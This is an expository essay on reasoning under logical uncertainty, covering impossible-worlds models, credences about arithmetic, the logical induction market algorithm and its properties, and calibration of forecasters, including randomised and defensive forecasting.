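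Some theorists require impossible worlds to obey a logic weaker than classical logic. Their agents still know every consequence that follows in the weaker logic, which is not much more realistic. Others count any set of sentences as a world. Their agents need not respect any inference, so the objection to Hacking applies here too.

Now suppose that worlds must respect every obvious inference. Then 999,985,999,949 cannot be prime in any world where the rules of arithmetic hold. The number is the product of 999,983 and 1,000,003, and multiplying these on paper takes only a few lines, each of which follows from earlier ones by steps such as 3 × 3 = 9. A world that respects each step also contains the answer, so the number is composite there. The same holds for any entailment that has a proof, so the agent is logically omniscient again, just as when a single probability function has to respect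 Elga and Rayo's chain of obvious entailments.

Skipper and Bjerring conclude that logical competence cannot consist in restrictions on an agent's credences at a single moment. They place no restrictions on impossible worlds and instead describe how credences can change when the agent reasons. They represent the agent's resources by n, the number of inferences it can carry out with a given set of rules. With n = 1, an agent can get from "(A and B) and C" to "A and B", but it needs n = 2 to reach A.

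In one of their examples, an employee wants a pay rise. The boss is in a generous mood only if she cycled to work, and her bicycle is not in the rack. Suppose the employee gives a credence of 0.7 to a world containing both facts, and each of the other worlds lacks one of them. No world yet contains the conclusion that the boss is not feeling generous, so the employee's credence in it is 0. One inference adds the conclusion to the first world, which keeps its weight, so the employee's credence in the conclusion rises to 0.7.

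Their main theorem generalises this. If an agent has credence x in A, and B follows from A in n steps, then some n-step process of reasoning would bring its credence in B to at least x. The agent can also become certain, in n steps, of any logical truth that has an n-step proof. An agent that can take no steps can reach no logical consequences, and one with unlimited steps and a complete set of rules can reach all of them.

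This model represents well the difference between someone who cannot see a consequence and someone who has not yet drawn it. As a theory of rational credence, it has two gaps. First, Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that it describes what an agent can infer but not what it should infer. Skipper and Bjerring fairly reply that nobody should draw every inference they can, because most of the conclusions would be trivial. Second, the model leaves the credences an agent has before it reasons as unconstrained as Hacking's does.

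The other gap appears when the agent finds a factor. In this model, reasoning adds sentences to a world and never removes any. Suppose the worlds in which 999,985,999,949 is prime have a total credence of 0.3 and also contain the rules of arithmetic. After the agent works through the division, they contain "the number is composite" as well. The agent's credence in "composite" rises to 1, but its credence in "prime" is still 0.3. To reduce that to 0, the agent has to discard the worlds it now sees are contradictory. Pettigrew's rule for ruling out cases does this, and he regards the two approaches as complementary. The model can describe how the agent reaches a discovery, and his rule describes how it should then change its credences.

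The amount of computation an inference takes also changes with experience. Someone who has proved a general result can later use it in a single step, which a fixed list of rules does not capture. Estrup (2025), in *The problem of logical omniscience*, proposes a framework that models how much computation an agent's inferences take as it follows a chosen strategy, and allows for creating new rules along the way.

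### Certainty about arithmetic

Another kind of compromise keeps the probability axioms but requires an agent to be certain of fewer statements. In arithmetic, one could require certainty of every truth or only of every theorem, meaning every statement that follows from a standard set of axioms. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that these requirements differ, because any such set of axioms, if consistent, leaves some truths unprovable. Mercier and colleagues work out how uncomputable an agent's credences become under each requirement.

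Suppose an agent must have credence 1 in every truth of arithmetic and therefore 0 in every falsehood. Logicians can code sentences as numbers, so formulas about numbers can also describe sentences. If some formula of arithmetic defined the agent's credences, we could use it to write a formula for "the agent has credence 1 in sentence s", which would hold for exactly the true sentences. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula can do this. If one did, we could construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "the agent does not have credence 1 in L", using the same kind of self-reference as in program D. If the agent has credence 1 in L, L is true, so the agent does not have credence 1 in it. If the agent does not have credence 1 in L, L is again true, so the agent must have credence 1 in it. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no formula defines the credences, and no algorithm can approach them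 even in the limit.

Requiring certainty only of theorems does not help if the agent also satisfies the Gaifman condition, which Gaifman introduced in 1964. The condition requires the credence that every number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the credence that the first n numbers all have it. This is natural if one thinks of "all swans are white" as short for "the first swan is white, and the second, and so on". Mercier and colleagues prove that an agent must satisfy the condition if all the cases it considers contain only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

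They also prove that the condition makes an agent that is certain of every theorem certain of every truth. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, shows how:

1. A finite calculation can check any single even number, and the axioms prove the result of every finite calculation. So the agent is certain of the result for each number.
2. If every even number passes, the agent is certain that the first n all pass, whatever n is. By the Gaifman condition, it must be certain of the whole conjecture. If some number fails, the axioms prove that it does, and the agent must have credence 0 in the conjecture.
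3. The same reasoning then applies to claims with one more "for every number" or "there is a number", and so on through all the sentences of arithmetic.

Gaifman and Marc Snir knew of this problem in 1982. They proposed calling a prior definable if a formula gives its values for simple empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", because these values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this definition gives up the reason for including arithmetic in the language, which was to state scientific hypotheses that need it.

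Without the Gaifman condition, an agent can be certain of every instance of a general claim and still have a credence of 0.9 in the claim. That sounds odd for an ideal reasoner who is supposed to survey all the numbers, but it seems an advantage for anyone else, because a short calculation can verify each instance even if the general claim has no proof.

The backtracking method described earlier then makes limit-computable credences possible, but computable credences remain impossible, as Program D shows. Mercier and colleagues give another proof, which makes clear what computable credences would let us do. If an algorithm could compute the credences to any precision, we could go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order and add either each sentence or its negation to a list. We would choose whichever the algorithm first confirms to have positive joint credence with everything already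 on the list. At least one of the two always has positive joint credence with the list, because the two joint credences sum to the credence of the list so far, which is positive.

The list can never contradict the axioms, since a contradictory combination has credence 0. So the algorithm would eventually settle every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting the axioms, and by Gödel's theorem no algorithm can do that. The same argument rules out lower semicomputable credences, because an algorithm that approaches a credence from below can also confirm that it is positive.

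These results don't apply to an agent under Hacking's rule, because it has to be certain only of what it has worked out, which at any time is a finite list. Mercier and colleagues want a requirement between this and certainty of every theorem. They suggest requiring only that an agent be certain of B, supposing it has learned both A and "A implies B".

If this suggestion applies to all of an agent's credences at once, it has the same problem as the rule about obvious inferences. Suppose the agent is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and logic. In a standard proof system, each line is either an axiom or follows by modus ponens from two earlier lines, so the agent would have to be certain of every line and therefore of every theorem. The suggestion is more promising if the agent is allowed some time to become certain of B after becoming certain of A and of "A implies B". Its credences at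 a given moment could then violate the probability axioms, as long as it eventually corrected each violation.

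## Logical induction: probabilities that improve with thinking

If an agent may hold incoherent credences as long as it eventually corrects them, we need a standard for judging them in the meantime. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed treating the agent's credences as market prices and requiring that no fast betting strategy can make unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount. They call an agent that meets this standard a logical inductor. Unlike the universal mixture, a logical inductor can be computable, and they give an algorithm for one.

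### A market in mathematical claims

Traders in the market buy and sell shares in the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the agent posts a price P_n(φ) for every sentence and must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at that price. The prices are the agent's working credences, so a price of 75 cents is a credence of 0.75.

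Meanwhile, a deductive process releases theorems. By day n it has released a finite set D_n, and it never withdraws a theorem. For example, D_n might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n symbols. A theorem whose shortest proof has a billion symbols would appear on day one billion, and until then the agent has to assign it a probability without a proof.

A trader is a strategy that specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell each day, depending on the prices up to and including that day. It is efficient if it can compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

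Most shares have no settled value yet, so a trader's net worth is calculated in every world that is still plausible. A world is plausible on day n if it labels every sentence true or false, respects "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything in D_n true. Like Hacking's personally possible cases, a plausible world may contain a contradiction that nobody has found. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

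Suppose an agent prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process releases "1+1=2" on day 10.

| Day | Shares held | Total spent | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50, and after day 10 it gains another 50 cents every day, so it exploits the market.

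A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the agent kept offering those prices, the trader could repeat the purchase without limit.

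The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market. It is a weaker version of the Dutch book argument, which faults an agent for any guaranteed loss, however hard that loss is to find. The criterion allows the earlier example's $90 loss on the 87,653rd digit of pi, and even a million losses like it. An agent fails only if some efficient strategy could keep taking its money forever at limited risk.

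### Gradual responses to prices

The agent has to set today's prices so that traders cannot exploit them, even though the traders see those prices before they trade. Sometimes no such prices exist. Suppose a trader buys one share of φ whenever the price is below 50 cents and otherwise sells one. At 49 cents it buys, and gains 51 cents if φ is true. At 50 cents it sells, and gains 50 cents if φ is false. Whatever the price, the trader gains at least 50 cents in one of the two cases.

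Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to vary continuously with prices. A continuous version of this trader might buy a whole share at 49 cents, half a share at 49.5 cents and nothing at 50 cents, then start selling as the price rises further, so a price of 50 cents is safe. In effect, traders can see prices only to a limited precision on any given day, though they can look more closely on later days. The same requirement allows a logical inductor to have sensible credences about its own credences.

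### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm has three parts. The first, MarketMaker, takes a single trader's strategy for the day and looks for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. Imagine adjusting a list of prices by adding, to the price of each sentence, the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, without letting any price leave the range from 0 to 1:

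new price of φ = max(0, min(1, old price of φ + shares of φ that the trader would buy)).

This adjustment is continuous because the trader's orders are, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader can only buy shares that cost $1 or sell shares that cost nothing, and neither can make a profit. For example, if a trader orders 0.6 − p shares at a price of p dollars, the unchanged price is 60 cents, where it orders none. If a trader always orders one share, the unchanged price is $1.

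The theorem guarantees that such prices exist but does not give a way to find them, and they may be irrational. MarketMaker therefore tries lists of fractions as prices until it finds a list at which the trader gains at most 2^-n dollars on day n in every world. It can check each list because a day's orders involve only finitely many sentences. Over all days, the trader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or $1.

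MarketMaker can defeat only one trader, but there are infinitely many efficient ones, so the other two parts combine them into one. Budgeter caps a trader's losses at a budget of b dollars by scaling down the trader's orders. Suppose a trader with a $5 budget is $4 down in some plausible world and places orders that could lose another $2 there. Budgeter halves the orders, so the trader can lose only the remaining dollar. It doesn't change a trader that would never have lost its whole budget.

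TradingFirm lists every efficient trader by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. From day k onwards, it includes the kth trader on the list with every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, multiplying that trader's orders by 2^-(k+b). These weights shrink fast enough that the combined losses can never exceed $2. If the kth trader exploited the market without ever losing as much as b dollars, TradingFirm would receive a fixed fraction of its unlimited gains and so exploit the market too. But the algorithm uses MarketMaker to set prices so that TradingFirm can gain at most $1 in total. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

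This proof protects the agent only against unlimited losses. With a $5 budget, the tenth trader on the list has a weight of 2^-15, or 1/32,768. TradingFirm's total gain is at most $1 and its other traders lose at most $2, so the proof guarantees only that this trader's plausible gains never exceed 3 × 32,768 dollars, or $98,304. For the hundredth trader with the same budget, the limit is about 10^32 dollars.

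### What a logical inductor learns

Most of the theory's proofs have the same form. If the prices lacked some good property, a trader could exploit them, so the prices of a logical inductor must have it.

The price of every sentence converges to a limit, P_∞(φ). If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high price, making 20 cents per cycle while never holding more than one share.

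The limiting prices are also coherent. If the price of a theorem converged to 90 cents, a trader could wait for the theorem to appear and then buy a share every day, gaining about 10 cents on each. Similar traders enforce the other probability axioms. As program D showed, no agent with computable credences can be coherent about arithmetic. A logical inductor's daily credences are computable, so they are incoherent, and only their limit is coherent.

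A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. If its price fell towards zero, a trader with a dollar could spend up to 50 cents on a share when the price dropped below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when it dropped below 25, and so on. The trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, which would all pay out in some plausible world. A logical inductor therefore does not satisfy the Gaifman condition. Its probability that a search of any given length will find no contradiction in its axioms approaches 1, but its probability that the axioms are consistent stays below 1 even in the limit, because the axioms cannot prove their own consistency.

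#### Learning before the proofs arrive

An agent could be coherent in the limit simply by waiting for proofs. A logical inductor also learns patterns long before their instances appear as theorems. Suppose φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... are all theorems, and an algorithm can write down φ_n in time polynomial in n, however long its proof is. Then

P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n → ∞.

For example, suppose a program takes a number n and, after an extremely long computation, outputs 0, 1 or 2. The axioms may not prove that it always does this, but they prove each instance, because one can run the program on n and record the result. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write. If the agent priced the nth such sentence below 90 cents on day n infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at a time, wait for the proof, and make at least 10 cents each time. So the agent must eventually give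 the nth sentence a high probability on day n, even if its proof arrives a trillion years later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

A logical inductor also learns how claims constrain one another. It may not know which of the three outputs the program will give on input n, but its credences in the three will sum to nearly 1 by day n if n is large. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, its credences in each group will eventually sum to about 3. This answers an objection to Hacking's rule, which allows an agent that hasn't yet noticed such a relationship to ignore it forever.

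If an efficient algorithm generates a list of programs that all halt, a logical inductor's credence on day n that the nth program halts tends to one. If the programs on the list never halt, then for any computable function f, its credence on day n that the nth program will halt within f(n) steps tends to zero. A logical inductor still does not solve the halting problem. When a program runs for ever but the axioms don't prove that it does, the inductor's credence that it halts converges to a value above zero.

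#### Remote digits of pi

Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient method can use. Let φ_n be the claim that the Ack(n,n)th digit of pi is a 7. The Ackermann function, Ack, grows so fast that its values here begin 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms. Suppose that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite selection of these claims in which the long-run share of true ones differs from one in ten. Then

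P_n(φ_n) → 0.1 as n → ∞.

The shares return 10 cents on average, so a trader could profit by buying them if the price were 8 cents infinitely often, or by selling them if it were 97 cents infinitely often. Hacking's rule allowed a credence of 0.97 in a claim the agent had not worked out. The logical induction criterion also allows this for any single claim, but not for infinitely many such claims.

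The digits have to be this remote because an efficient trader can compute the nth digit of pi by day n. A logical inductor would therefore learn those digits, assigning credences close to 0 or 1 to statements about them. Related theorems describe when its credences match how often the statements in less regular sequences are true.

### Domination of the universal mixture

A logical inductor can also make predictions about data. Suppose the language contains symbols b1, b2, b3, ... that the axioms say nothing about, and let these stand for the bits of a sequence. The agent's limiting credence in the string 011 is its limiting credence in "b1 is false, b2 is true and b3 is true". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these limiting credences dominate the universal mixture M. There is a constant C above zero such that, for every string x,

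P_∞(x) > C × M(x).

A computable sequence shows roughly why. Suppose the limiting credence that the first n bits match the sequence fell towards zero as n grew. A trader could then buy shares in longer and longer matches at ever lower prices, as with the unprovable sentence above. The axioms never rule out a perfect match, so all the shares would pay out in some plausible world. So the limiting credence in the whole infinite sequence must be positive.

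The mixture does not dominate P_∞ in return. If each bit records whether a particular sentence of arithmetic is true, P_∞ gives a positive probability to the set of sequences that settle every sentence without contradicting the axioms. The mixture does not, because a universal machine whose program came from coin flips would then have some chance of printing such a sequence, which Garrabrant and colleagues note is impossible. P_∞ is also a true probability distribution, so it avoids the missing probability that exposed the mixture to a Dutch book.

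An algorithm can calculate every P_n, and this result shows that their limit, P_∞, has domination, the property on which the case for Solomonoff's uncomputable prior mostly depends. The bound on the mixture's total squared error followed from domination, so a similar bound, with a larger constant, holds for an agent that predicts with P_∞.

It does not hold for an agent that uses an algorithm to decide when to stop thinking and then predicts with P_n, because Putnam's argument applies to every computable method. The normalised mixture is already the limit of a computable process. Logical induction adds a single process that learns about both mathematics and data, with theorems that also cover the credences on the way to the limit. But the agent loses the lower bounds it could calculate for M(x), because no algorithm can approach P_∞ from below.

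### No deadline for any particular credence

Nobody could use the algorithm in practice, because each day it searches by brute force for prices that balance the orders of a growing number of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a counterpart to Solomonoff's theory, not as a practical tool. The algorithm also cannot focus its computation on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, so it does not address Savage's worry about the time and effort that thinking takes.

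A faster algorithm would not give the agent useful deadlines. Suppose we could calculate, for any sentence φ and any margin ε, a day after which the price of φ must stay above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then determine whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. Look for a margin ε and a day after the corresponding deadline on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less.

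If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no algorithm can separate theorems from non-theorems in a theory that can describe computations, so no algorithm can calculate these deadlines for any logical inductor.

The criterion also doesn't constrain the price of any single sentence on a given day. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor, because traders can make only a limited profit from one day of bad prices. The same is true if we replace its prices for the first trillion days. So an observer who saw only absurd credences from an agent for a lifetime could not conclude that it was violating the criterion.

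This is a more serious weakness than slow running time. The agent in the earlier example wanted to know how much to pay for a bet that 999,985,999,949 is prime. It can treat that claim as one member of a sequence and learn from the others, but the theorems apply only late enough in the sequence and do not specify how late.

### Why the limiting credences fail the criterion

A market that posted the limiting credences P_∞ every day would fail the criterion, even though P_∞ is coherent. One reason is technical, since the definition requires computable prices, but the market would fail even without that requirement.

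A trader can construct a diagonal sequence from the symbols b1, b2, b3, ... by giving each bit in turn whichever value makes the string cheaper. Each choice at least halves the price, so the first 20 bits cost less than a millionth of a dollar, and the trader can buy 1,024 shares of that string for a tenth of a cent. It can then buy twice as many shares of the 22-bit string for half as much money, and so on, never spending more than a dollar in total. No theorem refutes any of these strings, so there are always plausible worlds in which the latest shares pay out, and the payout grows without limit.

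The trader can see prices only to a limited precision, so it may choose the wrong bit when two prices are very close. But because these prices never change, it can sell the mistaken shares for exactly what it paid and check the prices again at higher precision. A logical inductor's prices are still changing, so a trader betting against it might not get all its money back.

This does not show that P_∞ is a bad set of credences. According to P_∞, the trader has bought lottery tickets at fair prices and has an expected gain of zero. The trader counts as exploiting the market only because exploitation is defined by what a trader could be worth in any plausible world, however improbable. One could also defend the criterion by saying that it tests how credences change while theorems are still being proved, and that no agent ever reaches P_∞. This seems a good reply, but it means that one cannot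 justify the criterion by claiming that an agent with unlimited time would satisfy it perfectly, because the credences such an agent would end up with do not satisfy it.

### How much of the reasoning the traders do

A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an online post about agents that are part of the world they reason about, raised an objection that applies to both logical induction and Solomonoff's theory. Each theory starts with a class of practical strategies and describes an ideal that consults all of them and follows the most successful. The ideal falls outside that class. Solomonoff's ideal combines computable strategies but is uncomputable, and the logical induction algorithm takes more than polynomial time to combine its polynomial-time traders. Any useful technique that an agent could run, including averaging several models or penalising complex ones, is therefore already "hidden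 inside" one of the strategies, and the theory describes only the extra benefit of doing something impractical. By analogy, a strong chess player does not approximate the rule "consult all possible chess players and weight their advice by past performance", even if the player's moves are similar.

Another commenter replied that in chess, searching every possible continuation to the end of the game is optimal but impossible, while searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning is a decent method and recognisably a shortened version of the ideal. The critic answered that the ideal can be shortened in many ways and doesn't explain why some work better than others. For example, the first 100 terms of the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + ... give about 3.13, while the first three terms of a series that John Machin found in 1706 give 3.1416. Both series converge to pi, so their shared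 limit doesn't explain why Machin's gets close in fewer terms.

Garrabrant and colleagues' description of traders weakens the objection. In Solomonoff's theory, each program makes its own predictions about the data, whereas a trader can work with almost no information. If φ and "not φ" cost 80 cents together, a trader can buy one share of each and make 20 cents, whatever φ means. An agent's coherence can therefore come from combining many small corrections, none of which is a method of reasoning. The critic could still say that any combination fast enough to run is just another efficient strategy.

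The objection seems right about the algorithm, which gives little guidance on which traders to consult when there is time for only a few. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, then using standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices, but they leave open whether this would work well. The objection is weaker against the criterion, which one can use to assess an agent's credences however the agent arrived at them.

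One can also use the theory to model a limited reasoner without running the algorithm. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it has no way to be fairly confident in an unfamiliar program before it finds a proof. Levine suggests logical induction as a precise account of how its confidence could change as it searches. In a single encounter, however, the program would have to act on its credence on one particular day, and the criterion guarantees nothing about that day's credence.

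## When a limited forecaster's probabilities are reliable

The logical induction criterion allows any credence in a single claim on a single day, so an observer can only judge many of an agent's credences together. The usual standard is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days that the forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses.

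### Forecasts and frequencies

Suppose a forecaster has used three different probabilities over 1,000 days.

| Forecast of rain | Days with this forecast | Rainy days | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 30% | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The calibration score is the squared gap between each forecast and the matching frequency, averaged over all the days. Only the second row contributes, so the score is 0.1² × 300/1,000, or 0.003. Real gaps can be much larger. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote Philip Tetlock's findings about pundits between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

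Forecasts can have a good calibration score without being useful. It rained on 27% of the days in the table, so someone who said 27% every day would have a perfect calibration score of zero but wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, penalises such forecasts. It equals the calibration score plus a term for how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. The forecaster in the table scores 0.003 + 0.125 = 0.128, and the one who always says 27% scores 0 + 0.197 = 0.197, which is worse. Foster and Hart (2023) give an extreme case in which rainy and dry days alternate. A forecaster who always says 50% and one who is always right are both calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.

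Applying the calibration test to selected days also makes it stricter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. If dry and rainy days alternate, checking every second day reveals the error. If two dry days alternate with two rainy days, that check misses the error, because it rains on half the odd-numbered days and half the even-numbered ones. Checking the days that follow two dry days reveals it, because it always rains on them. A selection rule may use anything known before the day's weather, including the forecast, but not the weather itself, because a rule that picked only rainy days would make almost any forecaster look bad.

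### Certainty about one's own calibration

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that every agent with coherent credences is certain that it will be calibrated, provided it conditionalizes on each day's outcome before forecasting the next. For any selection rule, the agent gives probability 1 to the claim that, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days tends to zero.

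The reason is that the agent expects its errors to cancel. If it forecasts 0.3, it thinks the outcome has a 0.3 chance of exceeding the forecast by 0.7 and a 0.7 chance of falling short by 0.3, so the expected error is zero. This is true every day, whatever has happened before. By the agent's own credences, the average error over n selected days therefore has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.005 for 10,000 days.

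For its probabilities to be reliable, the agent has to see the outcomes as it goes along. Suppose a coin's bias towards heads is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent must forecast 100 tosses in advance. It gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each toss but expects about 90 heads or about 10, so it expects to be miscalibrated. More generally, without feedback, an agent expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if it considers them independent (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982, *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*).

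In Dawid's theorem, coherence alone makes a forecaster certain of being calibrated, so the theorem is no evidence that anyone's forecasts are reliable. In a comment on Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane described someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but will probably be wrong within days. Two coherent agents can also each be certain of being calibrated when they cannot both be right. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two forecasters who pass a sufficiently full set of selection tests must eventually agree. If one forecast exceeded the other by at least 0.1 on infinitely many days, a rule could select those days, and the frequency of rain on them could not match both forecasts.

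The theorem is awkward for an agent with a bad record. Suppose that each day the agent names a temperature that it thinks the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding, and that over several thousand days the maximum has exceeded it 80% of the time. The agent's prior gave each of those events a probability of 1/2 whatever had happened before, so it gives tomorrow's event the same probability. If the agent moves to 80% because of its record, it departs from its own prior. Dawid concluded that a forecaster should do so anyway, using its prior as one would a statistical package, only while it works, though he admitted that this isn't guaranteed to give better results. Kadane objected that no finite record contradicts a claim about the long run. But he also pointed out that to state such a prior, a person would have to anticipate every future discovery and its effect on their forecasts,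 which nobody can do. That seems a good reason for a limited agent to follow Dawid's advice.

### A sequence that defeats any fixed method

Dawid doubted that any coherent prior would be calibrated on every sequence, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no coherent prior is. In Oakes's example, the chance of rain is x + 1/2 if the forecast x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise, so no forecast equals the chance of rain it produces. It rains on about 80% of the days for which the forecaster says 30%, and on about 30% of the days for which it says 70%.

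In a reply published with the note, Dawid gave a simpler, deterministic rule, under which it always rains when the forecast is below 50% and never rains otherwise. At least one of these two groups of days is infinite, and the average forecast in that group is off by at least 0.5. The rule works against any forecaster, coherent or not, whose forecasts follow from the past by a fixed method. The diagonal sequence for a computable prior follows the same rule.

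Mark Schervish proved in 1985 that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecaster fails this test. Dawid answered that any computable Bayesian gives these sequences a combined probability of zero, which could be a reason to dismiss them. Belot rejects this answer in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013). However a sequence begins, an opponent can apply Dawid's rule for long enough to push the forecaster's average error to at least 0.25, either on days with high forecasts or on days with low ones. Someone else may then add any finite string, and the opponent can do the same again. This makes failure typical in the topological sense that Belot uses. It doesn't mean a given forecaster will probably fail, since topology assigns no probabilities. But Dawid's answer relies on the forecasters' own priors, which the critic doubts.

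### Randomised forecasts

To use Dawid's rule, the opponent (conventionally called Nature) has to know today's forecast before choosing today's weather. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), showed that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run if it chooses its forecasts partly at random and Nature cannot see the result of today's draw before choosing the weather.

Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%. Even someone who controlled the weather could not make it rain more often on the 49% days, because they would not know in advance which days those were. If it rains half the time overall, it will rain on about half the days in each group, and each forecast will be off by about one percentage point. If it rains more often, the forecaster can move to a higher pair of probabilities.

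In their later paper, Foster and Vohra prove that a suitable strategy always exists:

1. Allow only the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and fix the number of days. Treat the calibration score as the forecaster's loss and Nature's gain.
2. Imagine that Nature has to announce its strategy first, including any randomising. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed forecast. Over enough days, the frequencies will probably match the forecasts to within about 1/k.
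3. By the minimax theorem for games of this kind, it makes no difference who announces a strategy first, as long as both sides may randomise. So the forecaster has a single randomised strategy that keeps its expected score just as low whatever Nature does.

Forecasts of this kind no longer depend on evidence alone, since the same record can lead to a forecast of 49% or 51%. Passing the test also doesn't show that the forecaster knows anything about the weather, because the argument never assumed such knowledge. Alvaro Sandroni extended the argument to almost any test. If a test reaches its verdict after finitely many days, and a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would pass it at least 95% of the time, then someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass it at least that often, on any sequence. A calibrated record on an arbitrary sequence may show only that the forecaster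 is good at correcting its own errors.

### Deterministic forecasts and continuous tests

In 2004 Sham Kakade and Dean Foster proved that a deterministic forecaster, which doesn't flip a coin, can pass every test that varies continuously with the forecast. Dawid's rule does not vary continuously, because it treats forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% as completely different.

A short argument, in the style of later work called defensive forecasting, shows how this is possible. Replace sharp categories with three overlapping ones centred on 0%, 50% and 100%, so that a forecast of 37.5%, for example, counts as one quarter "low" and three quarters "middle". For each category, the forecaster keeps a running total of its errors (outcome minus forecast), weighted by how far each forecast belonged to it. It then chooses each day's forecast as follows:

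1. For every possible forecast p, multiply each running total by p's weight in that category and add the results. Call the sum S(p). A positive value means that it has rained more often than predicted on days with forecasts like p.
2. If S(p) is positive for every p, forecast 100%. If it is negative for every p, forecast 0%.
3. Otherwise S(p) must be zero somewhere, because it varies continuously. Forecast a value of p at which it is zero.

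For example, if the total is +3 for "low" and −1 for "middle", the forecaster can say 37.5%, because 3 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4 = 0. With forecasts chosen this way, the sum of the squared totals grows by at most 1 a day, whatever the weather. After n days, every total is therefore within √n of zero. Averaged over all n days, the error in each category is at most 1/√n, or 0.01 after 10,000 days. The same method works with finer categories.

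However, a continuous test misses errors that depend on tiny differences between forecasts. For example, on the diagonal sequence for Laplace's rule, 010101..., the rule's forecast is exactly 1/2 before every 0 and a little lower before every 1. Separating the forecasts below 1/2 from the rest shows that they point the wrong way every time, but a continuous test groups them together as forecasts of about 50% for something that happened half the time. The bound can also still allow large errors in categories that the forecaster rarely uses, because it averages over all days. Rounding the forecasts at random to nearby values gives calibration in the ordinary sense, but the forecaster then needs randomness again.

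### Patterns in only some of the bits

A forecaster can correct its errors without finding any pattern in the data. The universal mixture does find patterns, but its convergence theorem assumes that a computable process generates the whole sequence, and often only part of the data is predictable. For example, in a sequence of images of letters, each followed by its label, a simple rule may determine the labels even if no simple rule determines which image comes next.

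Bayesian agents can do surprisingly badly in such cases. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Odd-numbered bits | Even-numbered bits |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Fair coin tosses | Repeat the bit before |
| Pi | Binary digits of pi | Fair coin tosses |

In fact, the odd-numbered bits are the binary digits of pi, and each even-numbered bit repeats the one before. After n pairs of bits, each hypothesis has given the data a probability of 2^-n, so the agent's credences in them are still equal. It therefore gives the next odd-numbered bit a probability of 3/4. Seeing that bit raises its credence in the pi hypothesis to 2/3, so it gives the next even-numbered bit a probability of 2/3. That bit makes the two credences equal again, and the cycle repeats forever. Each hypothesis is right about half the sequence, but the agent never learns either half, and it remains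 certain that it will be calibrated in the long run.

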